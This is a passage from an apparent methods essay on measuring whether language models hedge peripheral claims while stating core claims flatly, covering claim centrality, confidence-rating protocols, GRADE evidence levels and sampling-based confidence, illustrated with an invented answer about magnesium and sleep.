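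Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, judge a claim's importance by how many other answers to the same question contain it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and the system splits their answers into claims and merges the ones that mean the same. A claim gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two, and 2 if it appears in only one. When two people rated models' answers to 50 questions, their ratings correlated with the weighted scores at 0.70 (p = 0.036).

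That p-value is consistent with nine data points, and the experiment covered nine models, so the correlation probably compares averages for whole models. This makes it weak evidence that the weights identify the right claims within an answer. Weighting claims by frequency is also risky when studying hedging. If all three models add the same standard advice to see a doctor, that advice gets the top weight even though no conclusion depends on it. An unusual claim that the whole answer depends on might appear in none of the three models' answers.

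A third method is based on the role each claim plays in the argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished the *claim* being argued for, the *grounds* offered for it, and the *warrant* that connects the two. In the magnesium answer, "Yes" is the claim, and the effects on sleep are the grounds. The warrant is the assumption that what happens to people in general will happen to the person asking. This assumption is doubtful for a younger reader, but it is unstated, so a splitter would not find it and nobody could rate how confidently it was expressed.

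Software can recover part of this structure. *TRUST Agents* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fake news, has a model return a logical formula linking the atomic claims, along with any causal connections between them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses tests from the philosopher Trudy Govier to judge whether a claim serves as grounds: premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and jointly sufficient to support it. Only relevance matters for centrality, because a claim can be central and still be badly supported. The method works best on answers that argue for something and would be of little use on a list of facts about magnesium.

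The removal test checks whether the answer's conclusion would still hold if a claim were missing or false. It comes closest to the definition of a core claim, and versions of it already exist. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) has a model rate facts from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience, and combines the ratings into an importance score. A fact gets the top salience rating if "leaving it out would seriously harm the answer". *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) has models summarise the same text in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words and tracks which information remains, on the assumption that they drop the least important first.

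Removing claims one at a time can mislead when two claims support the same conclusion. When one is removed, the other still supports the conclusion, so both look peripheral. The tester should also remove such claims together. With that change, the removal test is probably the best basis for the final decision, and rating claims against the question works well as a first pass.

### What happened when Wanner and colleagues falsified the key facts

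To see whether ranking claims makes a difference, Wanner and colleagues built a benchmark called VITALERRORS from 6,733 questions in six existing collections. Of these, 3,000 have a single answer, such as Geronimo's tribe, and 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then made two altered copies. One left out the most important piece of information, and the other replaced it with something false. In the false copy about Geronimo, "Apache" became "Sioux" in the first sentence and nothing else changed.

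The table shows average results in per cent. A *nugget* is a piece of information, taken from source documents, that a good answer should contain. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets the answer contains, and VITAL recall counts only the vital ones.

| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| | VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
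| | Nugget recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| | VITAL recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| | Answers lacking a vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| | VITAL precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| | Nugget recall | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| | VITAL recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| | Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
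| | Answers lacking a vital nugget | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

On single-answer questions, a false key fact lowered FActScore by only 6 percentage points but VITAL precision by 24. The falsified answers averaged about 22 claims, of which between four and five were vital, so one more false claim had a much larger effect on VITAL precision. Leaving out the key fact lowered the measures of recall but hardly affected either measure of precision, since deleting a claim doesn't make the remaining claims false.

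Flagging any answer with an unsupported vital claim caught nearly 90% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, and for others the source documents may have lacked the information.

Ranking helped much less with open-ended questions, where VITAL precision fell by 7 points and FActScore by 5. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, so one false claim was again a small share of the vital claims. Wanner and colleagues point out that nothing establishes whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements.

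The same difficulty would affect a hedging test. "Tell me about magnesium", unlike "Will magnesium help me fall asleep?", has no definite conclusion for a claim to support, so the line between core and peripheral claims would be largely arbitrary. The benchmark concerns false claims rather than overconfident ones, but it shows how easily an average over all claims can hide a problem with the central claim.

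### Where the marking can go wrong

Raters who can see the hedges may use them to judge which claims are central. Someone who reads that supplements are "possibly" risky, for example, could take the word as a sign that the point is minor. Raters would then tend to mark hedged claims as minor, and the results would show hedges concentrated on minor claims even if the model hedged central claims just as often.

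To prevent this, the tester can rate expressed confidence on each claim's original wording, then judge centrality and evidence on a version without the hedge. A prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) could help create the second version. It has a model pick out phrases such as "highly likely" or "doubt that" without any of the sentence's factual content, which gives the tester a list of words to remove.

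A claim's position is another misleading clue to whether it is central. Answers often open with their conclusion, so a rater can do well by calling the first claims core without thinking about what they support. VITALERRORS doesn't rule out this shortcut, because GPT-4o created the false copies from a prompt saying that the change would most likely be in the first sentence. A program that treated every opening sentence as vital might have scored well too. In a hedging test, the shortcut would measure whether models hedge more towards the end of an answer, rather than whether they hedge minor claims more than central ones. Min and colleagues also found more errors in the later parts of biographies, so accuracy can vary with position too. Raters should therefore see the claims in random order, and the sample should include answers that reach their conclusion only at the end.

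Labels can also depend on what else is in the list. In the original answer about "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", GPT-4o labelled the 1987 release date less important. It labelled the same date "okay" when the songwriters' names were missing. The label for the claim that the songwriters wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston changed from "okay" in the original to "vital" in the false copy. Rating each claim by whether the conclusion needs it, instead of ranking it against the others, should make the labels more stable.

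The use of GPT-4o for every step is harder to correct. It wrote the answers in VITALERRORS, chose which fact to falsify, split the text, labelled the claims and checked them. When the falsified fact was labelled vital, that may partly be because the same model had chosen it. Wanner and colleagues saw no reason to expect a different result from another model. They may be right, but similar results from other models wouldn't show that people would label the same claims vital.

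*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* gives reason to doubt a model's marking of central claims. The 13 models tested largely agreed on what to keep in a summary, but their choices matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly. When asked directly how important each topic was, the models gave ratings that did not match what they kept in their own summaries. Adding models from other companies may therefore not be enough. When Ning and colleagues checked facts with three model families instead of one, the results got slightly worse. At least two people should independently mark a sample of the claims, and the tester should report how often they agree with each other and with the model.

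### Marking the magnesium answer

The table below splits the invented answer about magnesium into its claims and lists each hedge separately. "Magnesium" replaces "it" wherever a claim would otherwise depend on the previous sentence. The opening "Yes" has no row because it largely duplicates claim 1, and a separate row would count the same evidence twice.

| Claim | Wording without the hedge | Hedge | Mark |
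|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep | None | Core |
| 2 | Magnesium improves sleep quality | None | Core |
| 3 | Nuts and leafy greens are good sources of magnesium | "may" | Peripheral |
| 4 | Large doses of magnesium can cause diarrhoea | "might" | Peripheral |
| 5 | Magnesium plays a part in muscle function | "appears to" | Peripheral |
| 6 | Magnesium supplements are risky for people with kidney disease | "possibly" | Peripheral |

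In claim 4, "can" replaces "might" because deleting the hedge would leave "Large doses cause diarrhoea", which suggests that they do so in everyone. "Can" removes the doubt while limiting the claim to some people.

Claim 1 is core by any of the four methods, except perhaps frequency, which depends on what other models write. Claim 2 is harder to classify. The question was about falling asleep, and claim 1 alone could support the "Yes", so a strict removal test would make claim 2 peripheral. It stays core here because removing both claims would leave the "Yes" with no support. Reasonable raters could disagree, so the tester should calculate the result twice, once with claim 2 as core and once as peripheral.

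Claim 6 is peripheral because the conclusion about sleep would stand without it, even though it matters more to some readers' safety than anything else in the answer. A tester who also cares about harm should record the risk of harm separately. If the person asking had mentioned having kidney disease, claim 6 would be core, since an unqualified "Yes" could then be dangerous advice.

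## Rating how confidently each claim is stated

The magnesium answer now has two unhedged core claims and four hedged peripheral claims. To compare them with the evidence, the tester needs to rate how sure each claim sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. Word lists, surveys about common phrases, human raters and model judges can all help, but they differ quite a bit in how they treat unhedged statements.

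### What a word list catches and misses

Counting words takes the least effort of any method and is easy to understand. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses its own short word list to measure how tentative language models sound when they explain their judgments of everyday moral disputes. The hedges are "may", "might", "could", "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". The boosters, which add confidence, are "clearly", "obviously", "certainly", "definitely", "absolutely", "undoubtedly" and "unquestionably".

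The program ignores capitalization and matches whole words, so the "may" in "maybe" doesn't count as a second hedge. It skips a match if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not", "no" or "never". The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words.

The magnesium answer has four hedges and no boosters in 48 words, so it scores about −8.3. That score indicates a very cautious text, although the answer's two most important claims are not hedged. A tester could apply the list to one claim at a time, but a rate per 100 words means little for a single sentence, which is why Van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out texts of fewer than 20 words. The tester is left with a yes or no for each claim, which happens to be right for all six claims about magnesium. The sentences below show how the same rules can go wrong.

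| Sentence | What the rules find | How a reader would take it |
|---|---|---|
| You may take magnesium with food | A hedge | Permission, with no doubt |
| The trial ended in May | A hedge | A date |
| Magnesium is not clearly effective | Nothing, because "not" cancels "clearly" | Doubt that magnesium works |
| No trial so far shows that magnesium clearly helps | A booster, because "no" is too far away | Doubt that magnesium works |
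| Magnesium does not seem to improve sleep quality | Nothing, because "not" cancels "seem" | A tentative denial |
| Studies suggest that magnesium improves sleep quality | Nothing | Less sure than a flat statement |

A longer list would catch "suggest" but also produce more false matches. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then read 200 uses of these words and found that none expressed uncertainty. They warn that their choices may not suit other subjects, so anyone who uses the list for health questions should first read a sample of its matches.

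Models are better than word lists at finding hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* used a model to extract the hedges from other models' answers. In a check of 300 samples, it found every hedge that people had marked, and 97% of those it extracted were correct. The tester still has to decide how much confidence each hedge expresses.

### What people mean by "likely"

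Surveys ask people what probability a phrase suggests to them. *MetaFaith* includes prompts that give a model a list of phrases with their probabilities, so it can choose one that fits its confidence. These probabilities come from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, an internet survey of mostly undergraduates. The blogger seanthimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated 5,174 people's answers for a similar set of phrases. The table shows both sets of values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

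| Phrase | Value in the MetaFaith prompts | Median of 5,174 people | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will happen | – | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Highly likely | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Very good chance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Likely | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.85 |
| Probable | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60–0.85 |
| Realistic possibility | – | 0.60 | 0.25–0.80 |
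| About even | 0.51 | – | – |
| Unlikely | 0.21 | – | – |

The two sources agree to within 0.07 on every phrase they share, so the averages seem fairly stable. Individuals differ much more, especially on "realistic possibility". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* gives the official British definition of that phrase as a 40–50% chance, below the median answer.

Small differences between the values assigned to phrases mean little, so "likely" and "probable" should get the same rating. In a quiz that Kucharski ran, more than half of the percentages people gave were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Answers this rounded support steps of about 0.05 at the finest, but the MetaFaith prompts give each value to at least fifteen decimal places.

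A confidence value of 0.21 for "unlikely" applies to the claim without the hedge. If an answer says that magnesium is unlikely to improve sleep quality, the tester can record 0.21 for "Magnesium improves sleep quality" or 0.79 for "Magnesium does not improve sleep quality", as long as the evidence rating refers to the same version.

The MetaFaith list has no entry for "may", "might", "possibly" or "appears to", the four hedges in the magnesium answer. The rest of the sentence can also change how confident a phrase sounds. In another MetaFaith prompt, which asks a model to rate how assertive a statement is, an evolutionary biology sentence containing "are likely to play key roles" has a rating of 0.267, far below the list's 0.71 for "likely". People who rate the assertiveness of a whole sentence may be answering a different question from people who put a probability on a phrase, so a tester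 shouldn't mix the two kinds of rating.

### Asking a model to rate the claim in context

A model judge reads the whole claim, so it can account for several hedges at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of judges in a system that rewrites answers so that the confidence they express is better calibrated. Three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families each score a sentence's confidence three times, from 0 to 100. The judges are instructed to go only by tone and wording, without using outside knowledge to assess the content. Random guesses should score near 0 and sentences without hedges near 100. For reference, the prompt also lists common phrases with the average and spread of the scores people gave them.

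The panel's nine scores show how much the judges disagree as well as their average. Yeh and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). The sum α + β, called the concentration, is larger when the scores are closer together. For scores with mean *m* and variance *v*,

α + β = *m*(1 − *m*) / *v* − 1

Suppose the scores for claim 3, about nuts and leafy greens, average 0.6. The concentration is 23 if their standard deviation is 0.1, but only 5 if it is 0.2. Yeh and colleagues treat this spread as a stand-in for disagreement among readers, but three small models may disagree about different things than people do.

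The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* That is encouraging, but the reference phrases in the prompt came from the same paper, which may have raised the correlation. Rank correlation also shows only that the judges put sentences in much the same order as people did, so it would be just as high if every score were 0.1 too high.

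The judge's instructions can matter a great deal. MetaFaith tested several models and prompts on 300 short answers with added hedges. The best combination's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the survey averages for those hedges, compared with 0.06 for a scoring set-up from earlier work.

A judge that gives the same scores on every run can still be wrong. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models numerical predictions about events such as floods and cancer. For each prediction, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They generally chose the same phrases when they saw the same numbers again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers. The models did worst at choosing phrases for certainty, and giving them the summary statistics directly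 did not solve the problem.

A judge of expressed confidence does the reverse: it turns words into numbers, so it may not have the same weakness. But most of the nine models were about the size of those on the panel. Before relying on a judge, a tester should compare its ratings with people's ratings on the kind of claims the test will use.

### Whose meaning to use

Perhaps a tester should rate a phrase by how confident the model is when it uses it. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, a tester could arguably rate its "perhaps" at 0.9. The study of uncertainty markers tested whether models are consistent enough for this. For 13 models and 11 datasets, the researchers calculated each model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it used a given marker.

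The averages from one part of a dataset predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. So "probably" can correspond to different levels of confidence in a science quiz and a maths test.

Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of that agreement came from treating "no hedge" as a marker. Leaving out sentences without hedges lowered the average rank correlation between datasets from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but hardly changed it for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Many models seem to separate hedged from unhedged sentences more consistently than they separate one hedge from another.

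The rating should reflect how confident a claim sounds to readers, even if the model uses hedging words consistently, because readers don't know a model's habits. If a model uses "perhaps" when its confidence is 0.9 but readers take the word to mean 0.5, the rating should be 0.5.

Readers of different languages may also judge confidence differently. Terranova and colleagues collected native speakers' ratings of 80 answers in each of seven languages. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain answers higher than English, French and German speakers did. Japanese speakers rated the most certain answers lower than speakers of any other language did. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Either way, a tester working in Japanese needs Japanese raters and can't just translate the English values.

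For about 11% of the answers, the raters' ranges did not all overlap. In English, one unusual rater was usually the cause, but raters genuinely disagreed about "There's a chance this is correct" and an answer beginning "I guess". The proportion was highest in Japanese, at 25%. Raters there disagreed about answers with two hedges, such as one that translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a."

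Terranova and colleagues also compared how closely internal signals, stated percentages and hedges matched the accuracy of 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers. Hedges, converted into the confidence people would perceive, came next, and stated percentages were worst. When a smaller group of models answered in their own words, hedges were somewhat better calibrated than internal probabilities, but both had large average errors (0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for internal probabilities). Calibration was best in English, though its lead over French was not statistically significant.

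These measures differ too much to be used interchangeably. For example, the percentage a model gives when asked "How sure are you?" does not measure how sure its answer sounded.

### Wording that needs a rule

The rating of plain statements matters most because the core claims in a selectively hedged answer are often plain statements. In both *MetaFaith* and the work by Yeh and colleagues, the judges' instructions or examples put unhedged sentences at or near 1. The five people who rated the plain sentence in section 1 gave it an average of only 0.78. A value of 0.95 is closer to the judges' ratings and leaves room above it for "definitely". The tester should choose one value before seeing the results and apply it to every plain statement, core or peripheral. Repeating the calculation with 0.78 is also worthwhile.

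A vague word like "somewhat", which section 1 distinguished from a hedge, should leave the rating at 0.95, but the tester should keep the word in the claim when judging the evidence. The same applies to "some people" in "Magnesium helps some people fall asleep". That claim needs so little evidence that stating it flatly may be justified. A model that learned to write vaguely would look better calibrated while telling the reader less, so the tester should separately record which claims are vague.

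"Studies suggest that magnesium improves sleep quality" could be a report about studies or a cautious claim about magnesium. Most readers want to know about magnesium, so raters should judge how sure the writer sounds that it improves sleep quality. "Suggest" lowers the confidence, but the mention of studies could raise it. The lists above aren't enough to determine the rating, so human raters should assign it.

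Some phrases, such as "this is a nuanced area", sound doubtful but give no reason for doubt. They could introduce almost any claim, whereas "the trials were small" identifies a weakness in the evidence. If a vague phrase like this applies to the whole answer, the tester should record it as a blanket disclaimer. If it applies to one claim, raters should lower that claim's confidence rating only as far as they think a reader would, and note separately that the phrase gives no reason. Section 7 discusses this performed hesitancy, which a corpus study has examined in models' writing.

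### A rating protocol

Two people should independently rate the claims in their original wording and in random order, without seeing the question or any evidence. The question would show them which claims are central, and they might then expect those claims to sound confident. If they saw evidence, they might rate whether a claim is true instead of how confidently it is stated. Terranova and colleagues showed their raters the question but told them to ignore whether the answer was correct.

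Raters may find that instruction hard to follow because most people already know that leafy greens are good for them. One check is to replace the content with placeholders, as in "Food A may be a good source of mineral B", and see whether the ratings change. Yeh and colleagues took a similar precaution when they collected scores for individual phrases. They put each phrase into sentences that nobody could verify, such as "The neighbour is home."

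Raters who see each claim in isolation won't notice if a hedge on one claim makes another sound more certain, as section 2 suggested a hedge on nuts might do for the unhedged claim about sleep. If this happens, their ratings of the core claims will be lower than those a reader of the full answer would give. It is still better to measure the wording alone first, because otherwise the rating of one claim would depend on the hedges in the others, and nobody could separate the model's wording from its effect on readers.

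The instructions should include a few reference points, such as 0.95 for a plain statement, 0.70 for "likely" or "probably", 0.50 for "about even" and 0.20 for "unlikely". Raters can then give any multiple of 0.05. The tester should report the average difference between the ratings the two raters gave before discussing their disagreements, and use the mean of their ratings as the claim's expressed confidence.

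Many studies report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. To use it here, the tester first sorts the ratings into bands. If *p*ₒ is the proportion of claims on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa can be misleading when almost every claim falls in the same band. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check whether 100 rewritten dilemmas changed the intended feature. One answered yes for all of them and the other for 98, so they agreed 98% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because chance alone would produce 98% agreement given how often each said yes. Answers made up mostly of plain statements could have the same problem, so the tester should also report the raw agreement and the number of claims in each band.

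A low agreement score can also reflect real disagreement between raters. In a pre-registered study described in section 8, the raters at first reached a kappa of only 0.498. A small pilot lets the tester find unclear instructions before the main ratings begin.

Once two people have rated a sample, a model judge can rate the remaining claims if it agrees with them well enough. The tester should check agreement separately for hedged claims, because a judge that only detects whether a hedge is present could agree well with the raters on the full sample without distinguishing "probably" from "possibly".

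In the magnesium answer, claims 1 and 2 are plain statements and get 0.95. Claims 3 to 6 get 0.60 each, a little below "probably" and above "about even". The 0.60 is a judgement made for this example, since the published lists above don't cover these hedges. Real raters might well put "appears to" higher than "possibly". With these values, the core claims sound 0.35 more confident than the peripheral ones. If plain statements got 0.78 instead, the difference would be 0.18.

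## Rating how strong the evidence is for each claim

In the magnesium answer, the two claims about sleep sound much surer than the four claims around them. A tester can check whether the evidence justifies that difference by looking up a published grade of the evidence, comparing the answer with a source in the model's prompt, checking each claim against a list of right answers, or asking the model the same question many times to see whether its answers agree. Published grades come closest to what the definition of selective hedging requires. Repeated questions measure the model's intrinsic confidence rather than the strength of the evidence.

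### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system for rating medical evidence. In *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*, Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt describe it as a way for reviewers to consider the limitations of their evidence explicitly and reflect them in their conclusions. Cochrane, a non-profit that publishes systematic reviews of health care, promises always to tell readers how confident they can be in its reviews' findings. Its reviewers use GRADE's four levels of certainty.

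| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate |
| Moderate | They are moderately confident of this |
| Low | Their confidence is limited, and the true effect may differ substantially |
| Very low | They have very little confidence, and the true effect probably does differ substantially |

*Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025), a plan for a systematic review, describes the usual procedure, in which evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from other studies starts lower. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, give inconsistent or imprecise results, or address the question only indirectly. They also lower it if they suspect that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it too, for example when observational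 studies find an effect too large for bias to explain. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a BMJ series on the method, covers the reasons for raising a rating.

The evidence on magnesium and falling asleep came from randomised trials, so its rating started at high. Mah and Pitre took off one level for risk of bias, because none of the trials reported how the researchers generated the random sequence or concealed it from the people enrolling participants. They took off another for imprecision, because the sample was small and the confidence intervals were wide, which left the rating at low. For deep sleep, they lowered the rating a third level to very low, because more deep sleep is only indirect evidence of less insomnia.

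A grade applies to one outcome, so a single treatment can have several grades. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Cochrane summary on cholera vaccines in which two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 37% after one year, 64% after two years and 80% after five. The certainty was high for the one-year and five-year figures but moderate for the two-year figure. A tester therefore has to use the grade that matches the claim's treatment, outcome and time span.

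Certainty about an effect and the strength of a recommendation also need separate ratings. Mah and Pitre considered the research too poor for doctors to make well-informed recommendations, but added that the trials may support taking magnesium because it is cheap and widely available. "Magnesium is worth trying" could be reasonable advice even if "magnesium works" goes beyond the evidence.

### Why a GRADE level is not a probability

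A GRADE rating of "low certainty" means low confidence in an estimate, not a low probability that claim 1 is true. The estimate here is that people on magnesium fall asleep 17 minutes sooner, whereas claim 1 is only that they fall asleep sooner. Claim 1 would still be true if the actual difference were five minutes, even though the estimate would be badly wrong.

High-certainty evidence can also show that a claim is false. If several large, careful trials showed that magnesium made no difference, the certainty would be high and claim 1 would almost certainly be false. A tester who copied only the word "high" into a spreadsheet would record a refuted claim as a well-supported one. The tester should check whether the finding supports the claim before using the grade.

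The tester has to choose a number between 0 and 1 for each GRADE level, because no formula converts them. One reasonable choice is 0.90 for high, 0.65 for moderate, 0.35 for low and 0.15 for very low, but using 0.25 or 0.50 for low would also be consistent with GRADE. The tester should choose the numbers before scoring any answers, then repeat the calculation with others to see whether the conclusion changes.

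The tester can also use only the order of the levels. For each pair of one core claim and one peripheral claim, the tester records which sounds surer and which has better support. The magnesium answer has eight pairs, and in all eight the claim that sounds surer has the weaker evidence. This result doesn't depend on any choice of numbers, but it doesn't measure the size of the mismatch, so a flat statement on moderate evidence counts the same as one on very low evidence.

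### Comparing the answer with a fixed source

If the prompt includes a document, the tester can check whether the answer expresses the same certainty as the document. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) does this with a model judge, which reads two texts reporting the same finding and decides which one expresses more confidence. The judge tended to reason more thoroughly about whichever text came second, so testers who use this method should run each comparison in both orders.

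This check needs no medical expertise and can show that the model dropped or added a hedge. (Section 7 covers studies of models that overgeneralise when they summarise research.) But an answer can match its source and still overstate the evidence, because the source may overstate it too. For example, a model with only a supplement advertisement in its prompt could pass the check by repeating claim 1 from it word for word.

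Scientific papers are a safer guide to the strength of evidence than advertisements, but not a completely safe one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) examines whether abstracts express results with a different degree of certainty than the same papers' discussion and conclusion sections. If they do, a model that has read only abstracts could learn a misleading level of certainty. The paper uses the term "weak hallucination" for this kind of error, in which the model states no false fact but misrepresents how strong the evidence is.

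Second-hand accounts can also understate the evidence. *Dietary Magnesium Intake Is Associated With Self‐Reported Short Sleep Duration* says that Mah and Pitre's analysis failed to find evidence supporting magnesium for insomnia. Mah and Pitre had reported a statistically significant reduction in the time people took to fall asleep, though with low certainty. A tester should therefore take the evidence grade from the original review.

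### Why a right answer can rest on weak evidence

Answer keys are popular because a computer can apply them in seconds, but they record only whether each claim is true, and a true claim can have very little evidence behind it. If a trial with thousands of participants showed in 2028 that magnesium helps people fall asleep, Claim 1 would be correct, but a model that stated it flatly in 2026 would still have had no good grounds for doing so.

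A false claim can also have strong evidence behind it when it is made. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh assembled 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Most had looked well supported. Someone who confidently recommended one of them before the trial was wrong about the medicine but may have judged the available evidence correctly.

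Keys are more useful over many claims, where they can measure calibration. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) use a key this way and also account for the evidence the model has. They trained four models to match their confidence before answering to how often they were correct with a given set of evidence. This reduced the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability estimates, by up to 60% on clinical diagnosis and on questions that require combining several facts. The models' confidence also depended on which evidence was present, not just how much.

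A test for selective hedging compares claims within one answer, which contains far too few claims to measure calibration statistically. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a more suitable method, in which raters judge, case by case, whether a model's confidence is proportionate to the available evidence and whether the model separates what is known from what is uncertain or missing. A blanket disclaimer such as "please consult a doctor" gets only the second-lowest score. According to the paper, such ratings can't establish calibration in the statistical sense.

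### How sampling estimates the model's own confidence

To estimate a model's intrinsic confidence in claim 1, a tester could ask "Does magnesium shorten the time it takes to fall asleep?" in 20 separate conversations and count the answers that contradict the claim. With *n* answers and *c* contradictions,

intrinsic confidence = 1 − *c* / *n*

If two of the 20 answers contradict claim 1, the estimate is 0.90. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.70 to 0.97, because 20 answers is a small sample. The model also has to run with its usual randomness. If it always picked the most probable next word, it would give the same answer every time, and any model would look certain.

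Repeating the original question and looking for claim 1 in the new answers works well enough for core claims, which most answers will address. But a new answer might not mention leafy greens at all, and leaving a claim out doesn't contradict it. Asking about each claim directly avoids this problem, although the model may answer a direct question differently from how it would mention the claim in passing.

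When researchers can inspect a model's internal calculations, they can measure its certainty by the probability it assigns to an answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) did this for medical diagnoses, using the leading diagnosis's share of the probability among the candidates. The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings averaged 4.6 for the fifth of diagnoses with the lowest shares and 4.9 for the fifth with the highest. A reader could hardly have told from the ratings alone which diagnoses were uncertain.

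### When the model's confidence and the evidence disagree

The evidence for claim 1 is weak, so a good answer would hedge it. When asked repeatedly, the model may give answers that agree or conflict, and it may state them with or without hedging. The table shows what each combination means.

| Repeated answers | Wording of claim 1 | Fits the model's confidence | Fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
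| Agree | "shortens" | Yes | No |
| Agree | "may shorten" | No | Yes |
| Conflict | "shortens" | No | No |
| Conflict | "may shorten" | Yes | Yes |

The hypothetical model from section 1 that was trained on advertisements belongs in the first row because its wording matches its own certainty but overstates the evidence. If developers had trained the same model to hedge everything about supplements, it would write "may shorten". That would give the reader the right message about sleep, but the model would also add "may" to the claim about leafy greens.

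When a model gives conflicting answers to the same question at different times, stating any of them without a hedge misrepresents both the strength of the evidence and the model's own doubt. Each reader sees only one of the answers, so the conflict is hidden from them. In these cases, a method that teaches the model to express its doubt would also bring its wording into line with the evidence.

Consistent yes-or-no answers show that a model is confident in a claim, but the model may still be able to report that the evidence is weak. It might answer "yes" 20 times out of 20 but, when asked about the research, correctly describe the trials as few and small. To catch this, a tester has to ask about the evidence in a separate conversation and compare the reply with the wording of the original answer.

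### Which standard a model should meet

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias argue that a model's wording should match its own uncertainty, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. They consider this achievable because the model's internal state contains all the information needed. Matching the outside world is harder, since a model can be confident in a false answer and have no internal sign of the error.

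In the studies they review, confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scores near the bottom of that range and gets 25% of its answers wrong. The model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5% by staying silent when unsure. If it hedged instead, it could give those answers with a warning.

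Yona and colleagues accept that this leaves "honest mistakes", where the model is confident and wrong. They think developers should keep reducing these by giving models more knowledge. They compare a trustworthy model to a doctor who doesn't know everything but distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

The comparison also suggests the main objection. A patient could reasonably complain about a doctor who was sincerely convinced by an advertisement. Someone asking about magnesium wants to know whether it works, and how often the model would give the same answer matters only as far as it helps settle that. On this view, as in the clinical rubric, confidence should match the strength of the evidence.

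How far the two positions conflict depends on the question. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to simple factual questions with clear answers and set aside long answers and contested claims. If someone asks which television station first showed an obscure series, a model without a search tool has only its training to draw on, and its own uncertainty may be the best guide available. For magnesium, a published review grades the evidence. The review may have been in the model's training data, or the model could look it up, so it is reasonable to expect the answer to reflect that grade.

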